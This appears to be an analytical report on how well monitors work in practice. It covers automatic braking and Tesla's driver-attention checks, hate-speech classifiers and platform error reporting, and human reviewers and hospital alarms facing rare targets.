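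Engineers can't simply make the system wait until it is certain. A car travelling at 45 mph towards a stationary obstacle needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², the maximum in Uber's system. It must therefore start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle. Each second of delay uses up 20 metres of that distance. A car that starts braking d seconds too late hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2avd), where a is its deceleration and v its initial speed.

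| Extra delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 0 mph |
| 0.25 seconds | 19 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 27 mph |
| 1 second | 38 mph |

But the earlier the system has to decide whether to brake, the weaker its evidence. A car ahead may still turn off, and a pedestrian may stop at the kerb. Better sensors and software can reduce both false alarms and missed obstacles, but for a given design, reducing false alarms means braking later or missing more obstacles.

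Crashes are rare, so false alarms can outnumber them even when the false-alarm rate is low. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A system that braked needlessly once every 10,000 miles would do so about 25 times for every such crash. Some drivers would presumably stop trusting it and, if the car let them, switch it off.

### What automatic braking prevents

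Automatic braking has nevertheless worked well on real roads. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) count it among the technologies that prevent crashes, citing a 2017 study in which Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often, and such crashes with injuries were 56% less common. The study was not randomised, and buyers of cars with extra safety equipment may drive more carefully, but that alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

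If Honda's system performs about as well, it probably prevents thousands of crashes a year among 3 million cars. That would far outweigh the 47 crashes possibly linked to unneeded braking, even if the true number were ten times higher. The complaints are a reason to improve the system rather than remove it.

Part of the explanation is that automatic braking doesn't need anyone to respond to an alarm. Radiologists could ignore the marks that computer-aided detection put on mammograms, and nurses could dismiss sepsis alerts. When an automatic braking system correctly detects a hazard, it slows the car directly. A false alarm usually causes only a moment of braking, if nobody is following too closely.

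### Drivers who learn the timing of reminders

Other monitors in cars check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla's Autopilot and similar driver-assistance systems steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The car can't measure attention directly, so it uses a proxy such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives escalating reminders until the driver responds.

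A short test on a track can show whether the reminders appear on time and whether people react to them, but not how people will behave once they are used to the system. Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), therefore gave 14 people who had never used such a system a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to drive for a month. Cameras recorded them in ordinary traffic. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

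Autopilot's warnings began with a silent message on the central screen and a flashing light. If the driver didn't respond, the car played sounds, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
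| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders became annoying, though they would seem more attentive to anyone who looked only at escalated reminders and lockouts. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

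Many reminders were false alarms, given while the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Tesla's sensor registered only turning force, so it could miss a resting hand. If an alarm counts as correct only when both hands are off the wheel, precision rose from 20% in week 1 to 57% in week 4. It rose because drivers took their hands off more often, which raised the base rate of hands-off driving, and not because the sensor improved.

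The required response was also a poor sign of attention. Drivers usually ended a reminder by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, or by turning a scroll wheel on it. During first-stage reminders, they looked at the road only 56% of the time, down from 77% just before, because many looked at the screen where the message appeared.

Long periods of inattention, which are probably more dangerous than short ones, did become rarer. The lockouts may have discouraged the worst behaviour, but the evidence is thin because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The study also had no comparison group, and it measured behaviour only in the seconds around reminders, so it can't show how distracted the drivers were over whole trips.

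Research on Volvo's Pilot Assist suggests that the problem isn't unique to Tesla. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers who had used the system for a month were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In a later month-long study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, one of three groups of drivers was distracted more than 30% of the time while using Pilot Assist. The software changed during the study, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the changes had affected drivers' behaviour.

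### The Autopilot recall

Crashes also test attention monitors. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109, and more than ten seconds before impact in 19 of those 59.

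The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so the monitor had classified them as attentive. These cases are clear misses, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the data don't include inattentive drivers who avoided a crash. Even the crash rate with Autopilot on is uncertain, because Tesla mostly receives automatic data about crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

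NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for giving Autopilot a weak attention monitor while letting drivers use it very freely. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million cars. The remedy made the warnings larger, increased monitoring just after drivers switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated violations. It also added an option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably.

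NHTSA doubted that this was enough. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a May letter to Tesla, listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nobody can tell whether crashes had become rarer without knowing how far those cars had driven. The regulator's own tests are more worrying, because when testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners of recalled cars also had to turn on the single-pull option themselves, and could turn it off even while driving.

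A more basic weakness of the suspensions is that they apply only to drivers who let warnings escalate or receive them often. A driver who has learned to nudge the wheel in time may never trigger a suspension, however little attention they pay to the road.

Nearly 99% of the recalled cars had the remedy by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so slow installation is not the problem.

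### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.9 million cars with the system after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million cars, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The agency is concerned that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. If so, even a driver who responds to every warning might learn of the danger too late.

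In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is among millions of cars, since people film and share unusual sights. But if they are genuine, some drivers can still fall asleep without the car stopping them, at least for a while. Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection.

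## Hate-speech classifiers on social media

Social media companies use classifiers to search for hate speech among far more posts than people could read. Hate speech here means an attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. A company may remove high-scoring posts automatically or send them to a human reviewer. Publicly available classifiers do well on researchers' test sets but poorly on ordinary posts. The companies' own classifiers are harder to judge, but there is some evidence from what happened when YouTube and Meta each suddenly changed how much they relied on theirs.

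### Test sets built from keywords

Random sampling is an expensive way to collect examples of hate speech. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 4 in 1,000 English tweets are hateful, so someone who labelled 10,000 random tweets would find about 40 examples. Researchers therefore usually search for slurs and other words common in hate speech, or collect posts from places known for abuse, and then pay people to label the results. Hateful posts make up a large share of such a collection. They train a classifier on most of the collection and test it on a random part they held back.

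Collecting test posts by keyword inflates precision, because it makes hateful posts common in the test set. It also tends to inflate recall, because hateful posts without any of the keywords never enter the test. But it may overstate the false-alarm rate, because the harmless posts in the collection contain the same words as the hateful ones and are harder to classify than ordinary posts.

Researchers also write test sentences themselves. HateCheck, a widely used set, tests classifiers on known difficulties. Its sentences are short, and some differ only in the group they mention. A good score shows that a classifier can handle those difficulties, but the sentences are much tidier than real posts.

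### One day of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues drew random samples of 20,000 tweets from all 375 million posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew one sample for each of eight languages and one for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet got the label that most of them chose. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

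The researchers then tested Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, along with popular open-source classifiers and two small general-purpose language models. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Across all models, languages and countries, it was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on academic test sets and 9% on the day's tweets. Perspective performed best in most languages.

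| Perspective's average precision | HateCheck | Academic test sets | One day of Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97% | 40% | 38% |
| Spanish | 96% | 51% | 34% |
| German | 96% | 54% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 95% | 31% | 15% |
| Indonesian | Not covered | 66% | 11% |
| Arabic | 90% | 19% | 10% |
| English | 95% | 59% | 10% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | Not covered | 31% | 7% |

Part of the gap is due to the base rate, since average precision falls when hate is rarer. In most of the samples, the 10% of tweets with the highest scores contained 70% to 90% of the hate. If flagging that 10% catches 80% of the hate, then at the average base rate less than 6% of the flagged tweets are hateful. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, that share would be 89%, by Bayes' formula, on a test set in which half the posts are hateful. The academic scores badly overstate the classifiers' usefulness,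 but the drop from 40% to 9% isn't proof that they are worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

The test sets also seem misleading in other ways. Perspective did better in English than in French on academic data, but much worse in English than in French on the day's tweets. Differences in base rate may account for some of this reversal. Another cause is offensive language that doesn't attack anyone's group. Such language was 2.5 times as common as hate speech in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Offensive tweets share much of their vocabulary with hateful ones, and on average they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a sample. Classifiers also flagged people who quoted hate speech to discuss it.

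Many of the misses were attacks on political groups. Such attacks made up as much as 66% of the hate in German, but few academic datasets focus on them. Tonneau and colleagues count a tweet that calls a party's supporters vermin as hateful. A classifier built to detect hate about race and religion would miss that tweet even when working as intended, so some of these misses come from a difference in definitions.

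Across the 12 samples, classifiers did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled the targets on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no clear difference. Twelve samples are not many, but the result suggests that collecting more examples of the same kind would help little.

With precision this low, automatic removal would delete mostly harmless tweets, so people would have to check what the classifier flags. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. If they read only 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

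These results all come from one day on one platform, and the Kenyan sample contained just 31 hateful tweets. Companies' private classifiers can also use a poster's history and the surrounding conversation. The two language models date from 2024 and were small even then, so their results are poor evidence about the best models of 2026.

### Classifiers that go out of date

Language and news keep changing after developers finish training a classifier. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) measured the effect of this using 256,173 reader comments that a large German newspaper received between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them. The researchers balanced the numbers of accepted and rejected comments, trained one classifier on the first 12 months and tested it on the remaining eight. They trained a second classifier, the control, on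 the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test month | Trained on the first year | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The first classifier's F1 fell by 0.18, but the control's fell by 0.12, so the later comments seem to have been harder for both. The gap between their F1 scores is a better measure of ageing. It averaged about 0.04 up to February 2020 and 0.10 from March, when the pandemic filled the comments with words such as "lockdown" that were missing from the first classifier's training data. The gap probably understates the effect, because only a third of the control's training comments came from the test period.

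These classifiers relied on counts of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, which made them especially vulnerable to new vocabulary. But Justen and colleagues also cite a study of Italian tweets in which the F1 score of BERT, a neural language model, fell by 0.23 within six months.

F1 can also fall because hate becomes rarer. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and concluded that most got worse at detecting the hateful ones. Their example is mT0-large, whose F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. But judging by the scores of models that labelled almost every post harmless, the hateful share of the sample also dropped, from about 50% to 30%. With those shares, mT0-large would have caught just under 50% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of harmless ones in both years.

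The same calculation gives GPT-4o a steady recall of about 80%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 36%. Perspective's recall stayed at about 35% and its false-alarm rate at 8%. The scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts from 2017, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. But most of the apparent decline in these models comes from a change in the base rate.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw says advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one. In 2017, The New York Times was reportedly using Perspective to approve about a fifth of its reader comments automatically. Publishers that still depend on Perspective will need to choose a new threshold for its replacement and test it on their own comments, even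 if the replacement is a better model.

### Dialects and coded wording

A classifier may also work less well for some groups of users than for others. If its training data come mostly from one country, it may flag another country's slang as abuse or miss that country's insults. Some people use slurs for their own group in a friendly way, and a classifier that has learned to associate those words with abuse will tend to flag their posts.

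Nigeria is a good example of the effect of local English. On Nigerian tweets, Tonneau and colleagues measured an average precision of 9% for Perspective and 31% for an open-source classifier trained on Nigerian data. The local classifier may have done better partly because its definition of hate was close to the annotators' definition. Average precision also combines misses with false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show whether Nigerians would have more posts wrongly removed than Americans.

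Other changes in wording are deliberate. People who know that a word leads to removal can misspell it or replace it with an innocent one that their audience understands. The earliest moderation systems relied on lists of banned words, and users easily evaded them this way, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Modern classifiers analyze the whole post and are harder to evade, but users can still see which posts disappear and adjust their wording. Developers can add a new code to the training data only after someone has noticed it. If the code is a common word, flagging every use of it would cause many false alarms.

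New words can change how a classifier labels a sentence even when nobody coined them to evade detection. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models classified more than 10% of the sentences differently after the change, while Perspective classified 3% differently. Additional training on deliberately difficult examples did not help. Three versions of one classifier that had been through extra rounds did slightly worse on the Reddit posts than the version that had been through only one.

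### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send its reviewers home. The company chose to let its software remove many videos without a human check rather than remove fewer videos. The removal total in the table comes from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and most of the other figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

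| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Less than half as many, according to YouTube | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that successful appeals give a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. This holds however unusual the people who appeal are, provided the second review applies the same rules to the same evidence. By this measure, at least 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were mistakes, compared with about 0.7% in the first quarter if removals doubled. The true shares were probably much higher, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

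Users appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters but were twice as likely to win, which suggests that the share of wrongful removals also roughly doubled. The increase may have been larger, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for most removals without human review, so users had less reason to appeal.

The software may have been as accurate as before. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that in a normal quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. In spring 2020, YouTube removed many such videos without human review. It also deliberately accepted lower accuracy on extremism and child safety, so the figures combine the effects of flagging more videos and skipping review. They don't show how much more harmful material YouTube caught as a result.

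### How random samples reveal misses

Companies often publish the share of removed content that their software found before any user reported it. This share was 95% for YouTube in spring 2020 and over 97% for hate speech on Facebook a year later. It doesn't measure how much content the companies failed to remove. If software finds 97 of the 100 hateful posts that a company removes, the rate is 97% whether the company leaves up 10 others or 10,000. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this problem and called prevalence its most important metric.

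Prevalence is the share of views on the platform that are of harmful content. To estimate it, Facebook staff draw a sample of views and label what the user saw (Facebook, 2019). A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The sample can include posts that nobody detected, that reviewers wrongly left up, or that people saw before the company removed them. Few organisations that run monitors sample and label the cases that raised no alarm, though auditors can do this with unflagged transcripts of AI systems.

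The method requires many labelled views when harmful content is rare. Suppose the true prevalence p is 0.075% and the company wants a 95% confidence interval from 0.07% to 0.08%, a margin h of 0.005 percentage points. With simple random sampling, it needs about 1.96² × p / h² labelled views, or roughly 1.2 million.

A company can reduce this number by choosing suspicious or widely seen posts more often and then giving each less weight. A post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that draws such samples every day and has a language model label them. The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the classifier that guides the selection is poor. But it can't correct wrong labels, so if the labelling model shares the classifier's blind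 spots, the estimate will leave out the violating posts that both miss.

Prevalence also differs from a miss rate, which is the share of harmful views that a platform failed to prevent. To calculate a miss rate, the company would need to know how many views the removed posts would otherwise have received, which nobody can observe.

### Meta's retreat from automatic removal

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, narrowed its automatic enforcement because it was removing too much harmless content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and an estimated one to two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. After the change, Meta still searched for illegal and highly harmful content but relied more on user reports for lesser violations. It switched off some error-prone systems, raised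 the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

Mistakes in the US fell by half within a quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. For example, if Meta had halved its removals and kept its precision at 85%, the number of mistakes would also have halved.

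Precision seems to have improved somewhat. The estimate for December 2024 implies 80% to 90%, although it may not have covered the same kinds of content as later estimates. Meta now estimates precision by having people relabel samples of removed content. It was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but with hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, that could still be more than a hundred million mistakes.

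Prevalence rose only a little at first. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, it went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose more, and its later history shows how hard prevalence is to interpret. The table combines successive Meta reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook (share of views) | Meta's explanation for the change |
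|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. If better-trained labellers caused much of the rise, the earlier figures were too low, including those that made the January change look almost harmless. Meta could distinguish a real rise from a change in labelling by having its reviewers relabel a stored sample from 2024 under the new procedures. The comparison may soon get harder, because the company is also starting to use AI tools in the measurement.

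The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, reached a much more negative conclusion in June 2026. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. The shares in the table are calculated from the totals Ynetnews reports, 2.2 million comments before the change and 5.6 million after.

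| | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

The share of comments containing threats and hate rose by about 70%, and the share containing bullying didn't change. Headlines reported a fourfold increase in threats and hate, but that was in the number of these comments, and much of it came from a larger volume of comments overall after Meta began to recommend political content more widely. The politicians still received four times as many threats. A new presidency began in the same month as the policy change, so Meta's moderation is only one possible cause.

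CCDH's classifier was about 79% accurate in a manual check. That figure presumably covers only the comments it flagged, because a classifier that misjudged a fifth of all comments would have flagged far more than the roughly 1% that this one did. If so, the figure doesn't measure how many abusive comments the classifier missed.

The removal figures are harder for Meta to explain. Automatic removals of the kinds of content CCDH studied fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods. If 20% of the earlier removals were mistakes, eliminating every mistake would account for only 7 million of the 17.8 million drop. Meta also relaxed its rules, so some of the remaining content may have become allowed, but much of it was probably abuse that the company would previously have removed.

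Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025. Both accounts could be true. Prevalence averages over every view on the platform, so a sharp rise in abuse of 100 politicians would hardly affect it. Much of the content that Meta stopped removing may also have had few viewers.

### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automatic moderation is. Since the second half of 2025, they have had to report accuracy, precision and recall in a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results from eight platforms. These results cover all kinds of violations, not only hate speech.

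Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it depends on the base rate. With base rate b, recall r and precision p, misses make up b × (1 − r) of all posts and false alarms make up b × r × (1 − p) / p. Therefore

accuracy = 1 − b × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − p) / p].

Solving this for b gives the base rate in the table's last column, assuming a platform's three figures describe the same set of posts.

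| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
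| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | None possible |

Pinterest, X and TikTok appear to have measured their software on collections in which most posts broke the rules, much like an academic test set. The figures from the three platforms with the lowest recall imply a share of rule-breaking posts closer to that of ordinary traffic. Ranking the platforms by recall would therefore probably put those with the most realistic tests at the bottom. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same posts, because its precision and recall would guarantee an accuracy of about 88% or more, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.

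YouTube's recall was only 0.15%, possibly because the company counted only fully automatic removals as catches and counted a video as missed if a reviewer confirmed it. Software that never removed anything would have had the same 98.9% accuracy as YouTube's, so the accuracy figure is not reassuring.

The platforms also broke down their results differently. The law asks for figures by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered only seven of the EU's 24 official languages. These gaps matter because Tonneau and colleagues found large differences between languages.

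Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform may estimate it by having people review a random sample of decisions, or it may count every decision as correct unless a user successfully complains. Under the second method, a platform could improve its score by upholding fewer complaints.

The complaints are numerous enough to serve as a separate check. Agarwal and colleagues cite a European Commission figure of about 165 million contested decisions in two years, of which platforms reversed about 30%, or roughly 50 million. If a platform had set a target for its error rate in advance, these reversals could show that it had missed the target. The law requires platforms to publish their results but not to set a target.

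## Human reviewers who rarely see a real threat

Most monitors pass their alarms to people, so a test of the software alone covers only part of the system. If a classifier flags 90 of 100 real events and a reviewer wrongly dismisses 30% of those alarms, the two together catch 63 events. Other monitors are people, such as the screeners who check X-ray images of baggage. Real threats are rare in both jobs, and experiments suggest that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of them.

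### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays, with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

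Part of the explanation is that people give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. In signal detection theory, a searcher answers yes when the evidence in an image exceeds a criterion, which works like a monitor's threshold. Moving the criterion doesn't change d′, which measures how well the searcher can tell targets from harmless images:

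d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the curve below it.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, a replication by Fleck and Mitroff, fits this account closely. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 displays for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Only ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The d′ values come from applying the formula to the average error rates of the other ten.

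| Displays with a tool | Misses, no corrections | False-alarm rate, no corrections | d′ | Misses, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 10% |

The searchers without a correction key distinguished tools from other objects as well when tools were rare as when they were common. Only their criterion seems to have changed, and this reduced their total errors. In 1,000 displays with 20 tools, the error rates in the first row would produce 2 misses and about 7 false alarms, while those in the last row would produce 6 misses and fewer than 1 false alarm. The stricter criterion is sensible if the two kinds of error are equally bad, but missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily.

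Fleck and Mitroff interpreted the last column differently. They argued that most of the extra misses were slips, in which people noticed the tool just after pressing the key for "absent". Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so they should make few such slips. Airport screeners, who have three to five seconds per bag, might make more.

Misses still rose from 4% to 10% in the group that could make corrections. The rise was not statistically significant, but the experiment had only ten people and could easily have failed to detect a real effect. Wolfe's team also found that forcing people to respond more slowly did not solve the problem, which is hard to explain if haste is the main cause.

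### Radiologists at work and in a test

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

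| | Normal work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

Chance could explain the difference in false alarms, but probably not the difference in misses. The radiologists missed 15 cancers at work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Still, 15 misses out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 19% to 44%.

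The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, this should have made them less careful. The cause hardly matters when interpreting a staged test, because the test overstated recall either way. Recall on the same images was 88% in the laboratory and 70% at work.

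Fleck and Mitroff had cited a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. That study measured the AUC, which would not reveal a change in criterion. Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a change in criterion.

Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who examine cervical smears, so the effect clearly isn't limited to hurried students. The review also suggests that rarity might cause half of all missed cancers in breast screening, but that is a bold extrapolation from one hospital and a set of fairly subtle cancers.

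### When reviewers get no feedback

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people more likely to flag ambiguous cases. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people single dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the scale dropped from 50% to 10%. People who learned after each answer whether they had been right became stricter about what counted as blue. Without this feedback, people became more lenient and called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Both groups remained about as good at telling the colours apart.

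A possible reason is that people without feedback notice only that they are saying yes less often and compensate by saying it more readily, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Experience may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, when fractures were rare, experts became less likely to report one, while doctors from other specialties became more likely to.

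Many people who review alarms get feedback only occasionally. A moderator, for example, may never learn whether a dismissed post was a genuine threat. Seeing few real threats could therefore make these reviewers either more or less likely to dismiss an alarm, and an organisation would have to measure the effect on the job. Lyu and colleagues also found that people trained with feedback tended to keep their strict criterion after it stopped, so a reviewer's training may influence their later decisions.

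### Bedside alarms in intensive care

Reviewers of automatic alarms have another problem when most alarms are false. Monitors in intensive care units track heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false and nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, or one every four to ten minutes.

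A correct alarm may also be useless, as when a patient's oxygen level dips briefly and recovers. Hospitals therefore often count actionable alarms, which require someone to intervene. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable. Most of a nurse's responses could therefore be unnecessary even if the monitor had perfect precision by its maker's definition.

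Alarm fatigue is the slower or weaker response of people who receive many alarms. Some hospital staff ignore alarms or switch them off, and US regulators have attributed deaths to the problem. In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made safer alarm systems a national goal. However, alarm counts don't show how many emergencies staff miss because of fatigue. A nurse may ignore an alarm for a good reason, such as having just seen the patient.

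Reducing non-actionable alarms can still leave them in the majority. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, describes a study that adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43%, reportedly without harm to patients. But if 20 of every 100 alarms had been actionable and all 20 remained, the other 80 would have fallen to about 46, raising the actionable share from 20% to only about 30%. It is also hard to establish that wider limits are safe, because the emergencies whose detection they might delay are rare.

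Alarm limits adapted to each patient would probably work better, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues note in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2018) that nurses may not set them because they are busy and already suffer from alarm fatigue.

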